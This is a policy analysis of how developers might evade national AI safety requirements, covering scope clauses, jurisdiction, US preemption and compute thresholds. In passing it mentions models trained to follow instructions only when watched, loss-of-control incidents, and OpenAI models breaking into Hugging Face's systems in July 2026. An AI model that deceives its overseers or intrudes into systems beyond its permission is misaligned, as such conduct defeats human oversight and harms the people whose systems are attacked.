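# Regulatory arbitrage and the reach of national AI safety requirements

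## The safety requirement and the ways around it

Under an affirmative safety requirement, the developer of an AI model must show that its activity keeps risk below a set level before it may go ahead. The burden of proof lies with the developer, so a regulator can withhold permission without showing that the model is dangerous. Regulators already treat nuclear power stations this way. Neither the European Union nor any US state yet applies the full rule to the few companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

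A country that adopted the rule would run into regulatory arbitrage, in which people change where or how they do something to avoid a stricter rule while keeping most of the benefit. AI development lends itself to this. A developer trains a model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations in a data centre to produce a file of numerical parameters, the model's weights. The data centre, the engineers and the customers can all be in different countries, and whoever holds the weights can copy them. A legislature that requires proof of safety has to choose which of these to regulate, and then work out what it can do about any that are abroad.

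### What the developer would have to prove

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to AI. The regulator names the categories of risk and sets an acceptable level for each, and the developer supplies evidence that the risks from its system stay below those levels. The paper's example levels are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control over AI systems, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power.

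The paper offers these numbers as illustrations, and a drafter could not copy them into a statute because they have no unit. A limit of one in 100,000 per year is very different from one in 100,000 per model or per company. The nuclear standard that the paper cites does have a unit, since it requires reactor designs to show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. The choice of unit also matters for arbitrage, because if each company gets its own allowance of risk, a developer can double its allowance by splitting into two companies.

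The evidence is partly technical and partly operational. Behavioural evidence concerns what the model does, for instance when testers try to make it misbehave. Cognitive evidence concerns what goes on inside it. In one test that Wasil and colleagues describe, the developer would receive 100 models, an unknown number of them trained to follow instructions only when someone is watching. The developer would have to identify the deceptive ones from their internals alone, on inputs where every model gives the same output. Developmental evidence concerns the training process, and at its most ambitious means mathematical guarantees about the resulting system. For the operational evidence, the developer would show that the weights are hard to steal, that its staff take safety seriously, and that it can detect an emergency and shut a model down.

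A developer may not be able to deliver much of this. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues knew of no finding about model internals that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and of few formal guarantees for frontier systems. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) favour an affirmative approach to encourage compliance, but warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear threshold. If that is right, a limit of 1 in 100,000 would either stop nearly everything or leave the decision to the regulator's judgement of the developer's argument.

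A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a particular setting. It is the standard form for such arguments in other industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to AI. A safety case states an objective, the argument that the system meets it, the evidence for each step, and the scope within which the argument holds.

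Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case whose objective is to keep the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise. A safety case requires more than compliance with a safety framework, the company-wide risk policy that most large developers now publish, because the developer must also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the safety case before granting a licence. Critics think safety cases create false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence of their effect, though most practitioners rate them well.

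The scope of a safety case matters for arbitrage. If a safety case assumes that the model runs on the developer's own servers, where staff can watch for abuse and cut users off, it does not cover the same model once its weights are public.

### What the enacted laws ask for

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American and European rules up to June 2026, finds that they have converged on a lighter set of duties: writing a safety framework, publishing at least a summary of it, and assessing and mitigating risks. The laws differ more on deadlines and audits.

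| Law | Safety framework | Deadline for incident reports | Outside audit or evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its voluntary Code of Practice | Yes, through the Code | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | In the Code, with exceptions |
| California, S.B. 53 | Yes | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Optional; developer discloses whether it used one |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Optional; developer discloses whether it used one |
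| Illinois, S.B. 315 | Yes | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Mandatory |

None of the four requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. Developers generally set and disclose their own risk thresholds, so they decide how much risk is acceptable. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have required developers to withhold high-risk models, but legislators removed that clause. Even the Illinois audit checks only whether a company complies with the law, not whether its model is safe enough.

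In April 2026 Anthropic chose to give Mythos, a model that can find thousands of software vulnerabilities, only to vetted organisations. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that choice, and that another company might have decided differently. Two months later the US government issued an export control directive that blocked access by non-US citizens, but this was a prohibition and did not require Anthropic to prove anything.

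Some American proposals come closer to a true burden of proof. The closest is probably the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying advanced models, and a new federal department would have to approve each model before deployment. The bill would also ban superintelligence outright, regardless of any proof of safety.

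Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something similar in an essay of 30 November. He wants legislation that stops companies from training or deploying increasingly capable systems unless they meet matching safety standards, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework would have independent auditors verify that developers meet federal safeguards before release. In September, Senate negotiators discussed a weaker version, which would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable, according to its report *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

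Other bills sound similar but put the burden of proof on the government. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, combines audits with a power to suspend development, but only where a company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", as quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October goes further. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and the risk would have to be foreseeable, imminent and greater than $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under either bill, a model that nobody knows much about could go ahead, whereas an affirmative requirement would stop it.

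### One developer, five places to attach a duty

Suppose a country enacts the full requirement, and a hypothetical developer, Larkfield, has its head office, its engineers and a third of its customers there.

The law can apply to Larkfield as an organisation and cover its security, safety culture and emergency plans. Larkfield can escape such a law by reincorporating abroad and moving its executives there, but it may not have to go that far. California's law covers only developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Under a test like that, Larkfield could avoid the law by moving its training work into a small affiliate with no revenue, unless the text counts the whole group together.

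**The training run.** Here Larkfield must make its case before training starts. It can avoid the requirement by using slightly less computation than the legal threshold, or by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. An early draft of the RAISE Act covered distilled models, probably in response to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, but CSIS notes that other techniques for making small, powerful models would still have escaped it. Larkfield can also rent a data centre abroad and have its engineers start the run from their usual desks. This looks like the cheapest route, since the company keeps its staff, head office and customers.

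**Internal use.** Before any release, Larkfield will use the new model internally to write code and help build the next one. Amodei wants risk assessments before internal deployment, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop its successor. Models are already dangerous at this stage. A coalition letter to the Senate from ARI (2026) and other groups complains that companies have not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. If Larkfield keeps the model on foreign servers for a foreign affiliate to use, a law that applies only at release never covers it, but an agent that escaped from those servers could still attack computers in the regulating country.

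**Release.** Most product law applies when a company offers something for sale. Larkfield can leave the market by blocking local accounts, which means giving up a third of its customers, or its foreign affiliate can publish the model's weights on a foreign website. The affiliate then sells nothing in the regulating country, but anyone there can download the model the same day.

**Local use.** The remaining option is to place a duty on the hospital, software firm or cloud company that runs the downloaded model. Such a user can test the model's behaviour and examine its internals, but it has no records of how Larkfield trained the model. It also cannot vouch for the security of weights that are already public. Demanding full proof at this stage would effectively ban hospitals and other law-abiding users from running the model, without stopping criminals.

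Moving the company gets Larkfield out of only those duties that depend on where it has its seat, leaving the market avoids only duties on sales, and training abroad avoids only rules about where the computing happens. Under a law that applies at several stages, Larkfield would therefore have to combine routes, so it would both move abroad and lose its customers. Staying under the threshold is harder to counter in this way, because a model outside the law's definition carries no duty at any stage. Publishing weights from abroad is also hard to counter, because nobody can recall them.

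### Making a rule and enforcing it

Whether the law covers Larkfield after it has gone abroad depends on two separate powers. Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's power to make a rule that applies to someone. Enforcement jurisdiction is its power to make that person comply, by inspecting, seizing, fining or arresting. International law gives states fairly broad prescriptive jurisdiction but strictly limits enforcement abroad. In the classic authority, the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice left states wide discretion to apply their laws to conduct abroad, but held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without a rule that permits it.

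The legislature can require any company in the world whose model has users in the country to file a safety case. Larkfield, now abroad, then breaks the law if it files nothing. But the regulator cannot send inspectors into the foreign data centre or switch off its machines unless the other government agrees. Within its own borders, it can act on a subsidiary, a bank account, a visiting executive, the customers, and the local companies that host or distribute the model. A proposed successor to the RAISE Act would fine developers up to $3 million a day for repeat violations, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*, and the Sanders-Casar bill carries prison terms of up to 20 years. Neither penalty has much effect on a company with no assets or people in the country if no foreign court is willing to help.

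The burden of proof makes some difference here. Where the state must show an imminent risk, it needs evidence about the model, and that evidence is on Larkfield's servers abroad. Under an affirmative requirement, the regulator can refuse permission until Larkfield produces the evidence, and can make access for inspectors a condition of permission. This helps only while Larkfield wants something the country can withhold, such as the right to sell there, so it doesn't help once Larkfield has published the weights and stopped selling.

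## Writing a scope clause that reaches developers abroad

A scope clause sets out which people and activities a law covers. To cover a developer abroad, it has to specify some connection between the developer and the country passing the law. Drafters have five types of connection to choose from, and each has gaps.

| Connection | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Place of establishment | Home companies, including what they do abroad | Foreign companies, and foreign affiliates of home companies unless the clause mentions control |
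| Place of training | Anyone who trains in the country, including foreigners who rent a local data centre | Home companies that train abroad |
| Sale or availability | Any developer that offers its model in the country, wherever it trained it | Models that a company keeps to itself or offers only elsewhere |
| Use of outputs | Work that a model does abroad for a local client | Harm to people who never asked for the output, such as victims of a cyberattack |
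| Effects | In principle, anything abroad that does harm in the country | Risks that have not yet caused an effect anyone can show |

A law's reach depends on its scope clause and on how it defines who owes the duty and what triggers it. The narrowest of these sets the limit. If a scope clause covers all conduct abroad that has effects at home, but the duty arises only when a company offers a model to customers, then in practice the law regulates only sales. For this reason, some existing laws look broader than they are.

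### What the existing clauses cover

The EU AI Act reaches developers abroad mainly through the availability of their models in the EU. Article 2 covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #3* (2024) notes that this includes models offered for free. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model is placed on the market when it first becomes available there through a download, a cloud service, an app or an API, which lets a customer's software call the model remotely. If the hypothetical developer Larkfield kept all its servers and staff outside the EU but served customers in the EU, the Act would cover it, and it would have to appoint an authorised representative in the EU.

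These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 2 also covers companies outside the EU when people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. The aim, according to Recital 22, is to prevent circumvention, for instance by a European firm that hires a foreign contractor to run a high-risk system and send back the results. But this output clause applies only to AI systems, meaning the products that companies build around a model, while the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk fall on providers of models. Larkfield could use its strongest model in a foreign office to produce designs for a German client, and the output clause would not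 trigger those duties. A drafter who wants outputs to trigger a safety case has to make the output clause cover models too.

The Commission's guidelines also say that if a developer clearly excludes the EU market, and another firm builds the model into a product and sells it there, that firm is treated as the model's provider. The firm is then responsible for the model, even though it has no records of the training.

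South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has some of the broadest wording. Article 4 extends it to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. But its duties fall on AI business operators, and a developer becomes one by providing the AI it develops to others. A foreign laboratory that does not provide its AI to anyone probably has no duties under the Act, even if an accident there damages computers in Seoul.

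California's S.B. 53, in force since 1 January 2026, has no territorial clause, so the courts will have to settle how far it reaches. Under its definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and deploying a model means making it available to a third party. Neither definition mentions California. Read literally, they cover a laboratory in Shenzhen with no Californian customers, but a court would be unlikely to read them that way, because California's courts presume that the legislature does not mean to regulate conduct outside the state unless it says so. The state supreme court applied that presumption in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011).

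The definitions do handle two kinds of restructuring well. The word "initiated" should cover Larkfield if its engineers start a foreign training run from San Francisco. The revenue test also counts affiliates, whether control is direct or indirect, so a developer can't avoid it by using a small affiliate.

New York's RAISE Act bases its scope on where the work happens. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 covers models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part" in the state. Under that wording, the Act may cover a model if one team in Brooklyn writes its training code, even if the data centre is in Norway. Amendments in 2026 brought the Act's duties close to California's, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

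Illinois enacted S.B. 315 in 2026 and added a mandatory audit. An auditor needs access to the developer's staff and records, wherever they are. A dispute about the law's reach would therefore probably start as soon as a foreign developer refused to hire an auditor, whereas under a law on incident reports it might not start until an incident had occurred.

### The federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, ties its main definitions to "interstate or foreign commerce", the usual phrase for Congress's constitutional power over trade between the states and with other countries. A frontier developer is an entity that operates in such commerce and has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A foundation model is one that somebody makes available or uses in such commerce.

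Foreign commerce here means trade between the United States and other countries. The bill would cover a Chinese developer with American customers, but probably not one that serves only China. A company would list its principal place of business and each of its US offices on the registration form, which suggests that the drafters expected some foreign registrants.

The bill's definition of affiliates has a gap that looks like a drafting slip. It covers entities linked by control "through an intermediary" but, unlike California's definition, does not mention direct control. On a literal reading, a subsidiary that Larkfield owns directly is not its affiliate, so the bill's size tests would not count the two companies together.

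The emergency power has much tighter wording. If the Secretary of Commerce suspends a model, the order binds the developer's successors and anyone who knowingly helps it evade the order. It also extends to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. Larkfield could not escape such an order by selling the project to a new company that an American court can reach.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

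### A model that never leaves the company

Internal use is the hardest case for a law that applies only once a model is released. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) notes that OpenAI's technical report attributed the broadest confirmed role in the break-in to a research model used only internally. She warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the EU Act.

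The case for covering such models rests on Recital 97, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles. It exempts a company's own model used for purely internal processes, provided those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons. The Commission infers that if either condition fails, the internal use counts as placing the model on the market. Its FAQ lists such use alongside APIs and downloads.

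How much this covers depends on the word "essential". If Larkfield uses an unreleased model to screen every European customer's requests for abuse, the service depends on that model and the Commission has a decent case. The case is weaker if the model writes code for the next product. Larkfield would argue that it could have built the product without the model, only more slowly, and that the recital is about providing a service, not developing one. An experimental model that contributes to no product is probably outside the Act, because Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

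Distillation is harder to classify. Larkfield could train a large model, keep it in-house, and sell Europeans a small model trained on its outputs. The large model seems essential, because the small one could not exist in its present form without it. But Larkfield could delete the large model once the small one was trained, and its European service would continue.

The argument is open to doubt even for the screening model. The articles define making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market, and a company whose own staff use its own model doesn't obviously supply anything. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a recital cannot override the wording of the articles. Nor does a recital that removes duties in one situation automatically impose them in all others. The Commission accepts that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court can give an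 authoritative interpretation. A drafter elsewhere should probably not rely on copying the European wording.

The condition about people's rights could matter more after an accident, since agents that break into a hospital's records clearly affect the patients' rights. But a requirement to prove safety in advance needs a trigger that applies before any harm happens.

The Act does apply earlier to a model headed for the European market. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the compute threshold for systemic risk, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The provider must also assess risks that stem from the model's development. A developer that plans a European release therefore has duties during the months of internal use before it, while one with no such plan can still argue that it has none.

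American drafters have dealt with internal use more directly. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The FRONTIER Act would require similar summaries, normally every three months. Licensed assessors would also examine the largest developers' internal use, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend that use.

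The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, shows how easily a definition can leave out internal use. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that companies offer to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a test, with an unreleased OpenAI model.

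### What international law allows

International law generally requires a genuine connection between a state and the conduct it regulates. A company that has its seat in the country or makes a sale there meets this requirement. Foreign subsidiaries are more contentious, because a company normally has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated. Since 2012, US sanctions on Iran have addressed this by covering foreign firms that Americans own or control and imposing the civil penalty on the American parent. A safety law could likewise make Larkfield responsible for training by any company it controls.

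The effects doctrine goes further by letting a state regulate foreigners' conduct abroad because of its effects at home. It grew out of competition law. In *Alcoa* (1945), a US court held that American law covered a cartel of foreign aluminium producers if they had intended to affect imports into the United States and had done so. Other governments objected for decades, but the EU now has its own version. In *Intel* (2017), the Court of Justice accepted jurisdiction where it was foreseeable that conduct abroad would have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU, and held that probable effects were enough.

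A test based on probable effects suits AI catastrophes poorly because safety requirements deal largely with unlikely events. A training run with a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster has no probable effect on any country. A regulator could reply that exposure to the risk is itself an effect, or that a small chance of an enormous harm should count as substantial, but neither *Alcoa* nor *Intel* goes that far.

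The protective principle might serve better. It lets a state act against conduct abroad that threatens its security, and states have used it mainly against counterfeiting and espionage. Extending it to commercial research would invite objections, partly because every other state could make the same claim, and if they all did, Larkfield would need permission from nearly 200 governments before starting a training run.

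Larkfield could not defend itself merely by showing that its conduct was legal where it took place. In *Hartford Fire* (1993), London reinsurers argued that British law allowed what they had done. The US Supreme Court found no conflict because they could obey both countries' laws. A company that may legally train with or without a safety case is in the same position. A true conflict would arise if the foreign state prohibited Larkfield from handing over the evidence, for example by treating model weights or security arrangements as state secrets. A regulator that insists on proof is more likely to face this problem than one that only collects published policies.

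### The American presumption against reach

US courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Supreme Court set out a two-step test. A court first looks for a clear indication that a provision applies abroad. If it finds none, it identifies the provision's focus and checks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States.

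The FRONTIER Act could easily fail at the first step. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a general reference to "foreign commerce" does not rebut the presumption against extraterritoriality. In *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), it held that the presumption also stands for a trademark law that covers all commerce Congress can regulate.

At the second step, duties tied to deployment should be enforceable against foreign developers, because offering a model to American users is conduct in the United States. The provisions on development and internal use are weaker. If Larkfield's Norwegian affiliate trains and uses a model in Norway, most of the relevant conduct is in Norway. A court might still find enough domestic conduct if executives in California ordered the training run.

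Congress could fix this with one sentence. The FRONTIER Act lacks a clause like the one in the Commodity Exchange Act, which since 2010 has applied US rules on swaps, a kind of financial contract, to activities abroad that have a "direct and significant" connection with activities in the United States or effect on its commerce.

A national legislature that wanted to avoid most of these problems could start from something like this:

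> This Act applies to a person established in this country, and to any entity that person controls, wherever either of them trains or uses a covered model. It applies to a person established anywhere who offers users in this country a covered model, a model trained in substantial part on its outputs, or a service that depends on either. It also applies to a person established anywhere whose training or use of a covered model abroad has a direct and significant connection with activities in this country. "Use" includes use by the developer's own staff and affiliates.

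The first sentence covers Larkfield when it trains abroad but keeps its head office at home. The second covers Larkfield after it has moved, for as long as it wants local customers. The second sentence also covers a large unreleased model from which a small one was distilled. The sentence on significant connections is the speculative part, and courts might narrow it or strike it down, so the Act should provide that the rest survives. The definition of "use" avoids the European argument about which internal processes are essential.

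The duty itself needs equally broad wording. A broad scope clause would achieve very little if the text then required a safety case only "before release".

### How far one American state can go

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate and foreign commerce. Courts infer that this power also limits state laws, even where Congress has not legislated. This limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause. Industry groups have long argued that it forbids any state law whose practical effect is to control conduct in other states. If that were right, California could do very little about a model trained in Texas.

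The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in cramped conditions, wherever the farm was, and nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. The Court let the law stand. The producers had conceded that it did not discriminate against other states, and the Court found no general rule against laws that change how people do business elsewhere.

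A state law that lets companies offer only models with an approved safety case would be similar to California's pork law. The argument applies less well to internal use, where nobody sells anything in the state. *Ross* distinguished the pork law from laws that directly regulate transactions elsewhere by people with no connection to the state. Six justices also preserved a balancing test, under which a law falls if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. California could probably regulate what a company headquartered in San Francisco does with a model in Norway, but it would have a much harder time regulating what a Norwegian company does there.

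Foreign developers have arguments that the pork producers lacked. The Supreme Court has held some state measures on foreign commerce to a stricter standard, because the country may need a uniform policy toward other nations. In *Crosby* (2000), it struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business with Burma, because the law interfered with federal sanctions. If Washington were negotiating AI rules with China, a Chinese developer could cite *Crosby* to challenge a state requirement aimed at it.

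### Preemption and the proposed federal floor

Congress can also displace state law outright, which is called preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft in June 2026 that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, has a narrower clause with no end date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, external audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of laws the clause targets.

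The clause would probably also rule out a state affirmative safety requirement. Its paragraph on audits covers any requirement related to catastrophic risk that makes a developer obtain certification or "other approval" as a condition of training or releasing a model. A licence that depends on a safety case fits that description.

The bill's bar on state duties also protects more developers than the bill regulates. It covers obligations on anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, while the federal duties apply only above a compute threshold and only to companies in interstate or foreign commerce. If a court held that the federal duties on internal use do not apply abroad, no state could impose its own rules on the same subjects.

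States could still regulate those who use AI, provided they impose no substantive obligations on developers. Illinois, for example, could perhaps forbid its hospitals to run a model that has no published safety case. That would put pressure on the developer only through its customers, and the developer might argue in court that the ban was in effect an obligation on developers.

The executive branch has tried to limit state AI laws without an act of Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that cut some states off from certain broadband funds and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules can implicitly override conflicting state ones. EPIC, a privacy group,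 replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law. Political pressure may have achieved more so far. Utah's frontier AI bill died in the state senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

On November 19, Trahan published an updated summary of the bill that replaces the preemption clause with "floor preemption". The federal law would override only state laws that protect less than it does, as Broadband Breakfast explains in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of November. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November,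 which improves the odds that floor preemption will pass.

At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA objected that differing state rules could drive some services out of states where compliance is too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That would be regulatory arbitrage within one country. EPIC's Alan Butler replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections, and that courts could resolve direct conflicts under ordinary preemption rules.

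A state law that demanded proof of safety would presumably count as more protective than a federal law based on disclosure and audits. The comparison would be harder if, for example, the state law required stronger evidence but covered fewer foreign developers. The new text would have to specify who decides which law is more protective overall.

A floor could extend the states' reach, because Congress may authorise state laws that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid. But the courts require Congress to do so in unmistakably clear terms. A sentence that only saves "more protective" state laws might protect them from federal preemption and still leave them open to a dormant Commerce Clause challenge.

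## Setting thresholds that developers cannot easily stay under

A developer within a law's reach may still have no obligations under it because its model or company is too small. Most AI laws measure a model's size by its training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. Some also set a threshold for the developer's revenue or spending.

| Law | Threshold | What it is meant to pick out |
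|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Commission guidelines | 10^23 FLOP, and the model can generate language, or images or video from text | Models with a wide enough range of abilities to be "general-purpose" |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Models that match the most advanced ones, whose providers must manage systemic risk |
| US state laws | 10^26 FLOP | Frontier models |
| US state laws | More than $500 million annual revenue | Developers big enough to carry the heavier duties |
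| FRONTIER Act, large developer | 10^26 FLOP, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Developers that must publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | 10^26 FLOP, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Developers that must also hire a licensed outside assessor |

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers typically use about 10^23 FLOP to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the consultation draft had suggested 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its smallest example models were non-commercial research projects that the Act should not cover. The figure is only indicative. A smaller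 model still counts as general-purpose if its abilities are unusually broad. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, however much compute was used to train it.

The 10^25 threshold matters more for safety. Above it, the Act presumes that a model is among the most capable, and the provider has to supply the evidence if it wants to rebut this. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, and the provider cannot rely on safeguards it has added. The Act puts the burden of proof on the provider here, which it rarely does elsewhere, but the provider has to prove that its model is not among the most capable rather than that it is safe.

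### Who can move the number

The EU's 10^25 threshold dates from 2023. France and Germany have pushed to raise it to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission can raise it by delegated act, without new legislation. By April 2026 it had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. A higher threshold would let the regulator concentrate on fewer models. It would also release developers whose models fall between the old threshold and the new one, unless the Commission used its power to designate individual models that are as capable as those above the threshold.

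The FRONTIER Act is less flexible. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan includes a power for a Commerce Department official to raise the thresholds by rule, but no power to lower them. That is a serious weakness, because better training methods keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires. If models trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP became dangerous, the official would have to ask Congress to lower the thresholds.

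### How precisely anyone can measure compute

For a standard language model, the usual estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens uses about 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the American threshold. With 420 billion parameters it would be just above. A developer that wants to stay under can therefore do so by making its model very slightly smaller.

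A regulator can check a developer's claim about how much compute it used by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half its peak speed takes about 23 days to perform 10^26 FLOP.

Neither method is exact, and the European Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, the true figure is within 30 per cent of it. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10^25. One fix is to require developers to notify the regulator at about three-quarters of the threshold, so that an honest error cannot leave a covered model unreported.

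### Adding up the stages of training

Developers used to put nearly all their compute into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. They now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Suppose Larkfield uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for everything afterwards. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 exceeds the American threshold, but neither stage does so alone.

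California's law counts the original training run together with "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The FRONTIER Act counts the original run and any "substantial modification", but leaves officials to decide what is substantial. If they judge each change separately, Larkfield could divide its later training into 20 updates of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, argue that none is substantial, and report only the original run's 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The rule should require officials to add up the changes before deciding whether they are substantial.

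Larkfield's pre-training compute alone is eight times the EU threshold, so splitting matters more for smaller models. The Commission treats all of a provider's work on a model as part of the same model, from the start of the main pre-training run until after release. If Larkfield trains three models separately and merges their weights, it must count the compute for all three. If it generates 100 synthetic training examples in-house and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100.

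The Commission excludes some compute from the total, including compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible. Larkfield could shrink its total by publishing its synthetic data, though its competitors could then train on it too. The Commission also excludes compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", but does not address lessons learnt by AI systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a case in which a covered model discovers a better design, which the developer then uses to train a new model with much less compute. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, so one could argue that the first model's work belongs in the new model's total, but it would be very hard to determine how much of it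 to count.

### Thinking longer and learning from a bigger model

Larkfield can also keep training below the threshold and use more compute when the model runs. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reasons before it answers and does better on many tasks when it has more time to think. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. This shows that a developer could stay under the threshold without giving up much capability, though it isn't evidence of avoidance, because OpenAI had ordinary commercial reasons to make a small, cheap model.

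None of the laws in the table counts the compute that customers use to run a model. Counting it would be a mistake, because nobody knows the total in advance and a popular but harmless chatbot could accumulate an enormous one. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would be closer to what regulators care about, but Ball and Ramakrishnan object that it would discourage developers from looking for those capabilities. The EU's power to designate a model partly avoids this problem, since the Commission can act without waiting for the developer to find anything.

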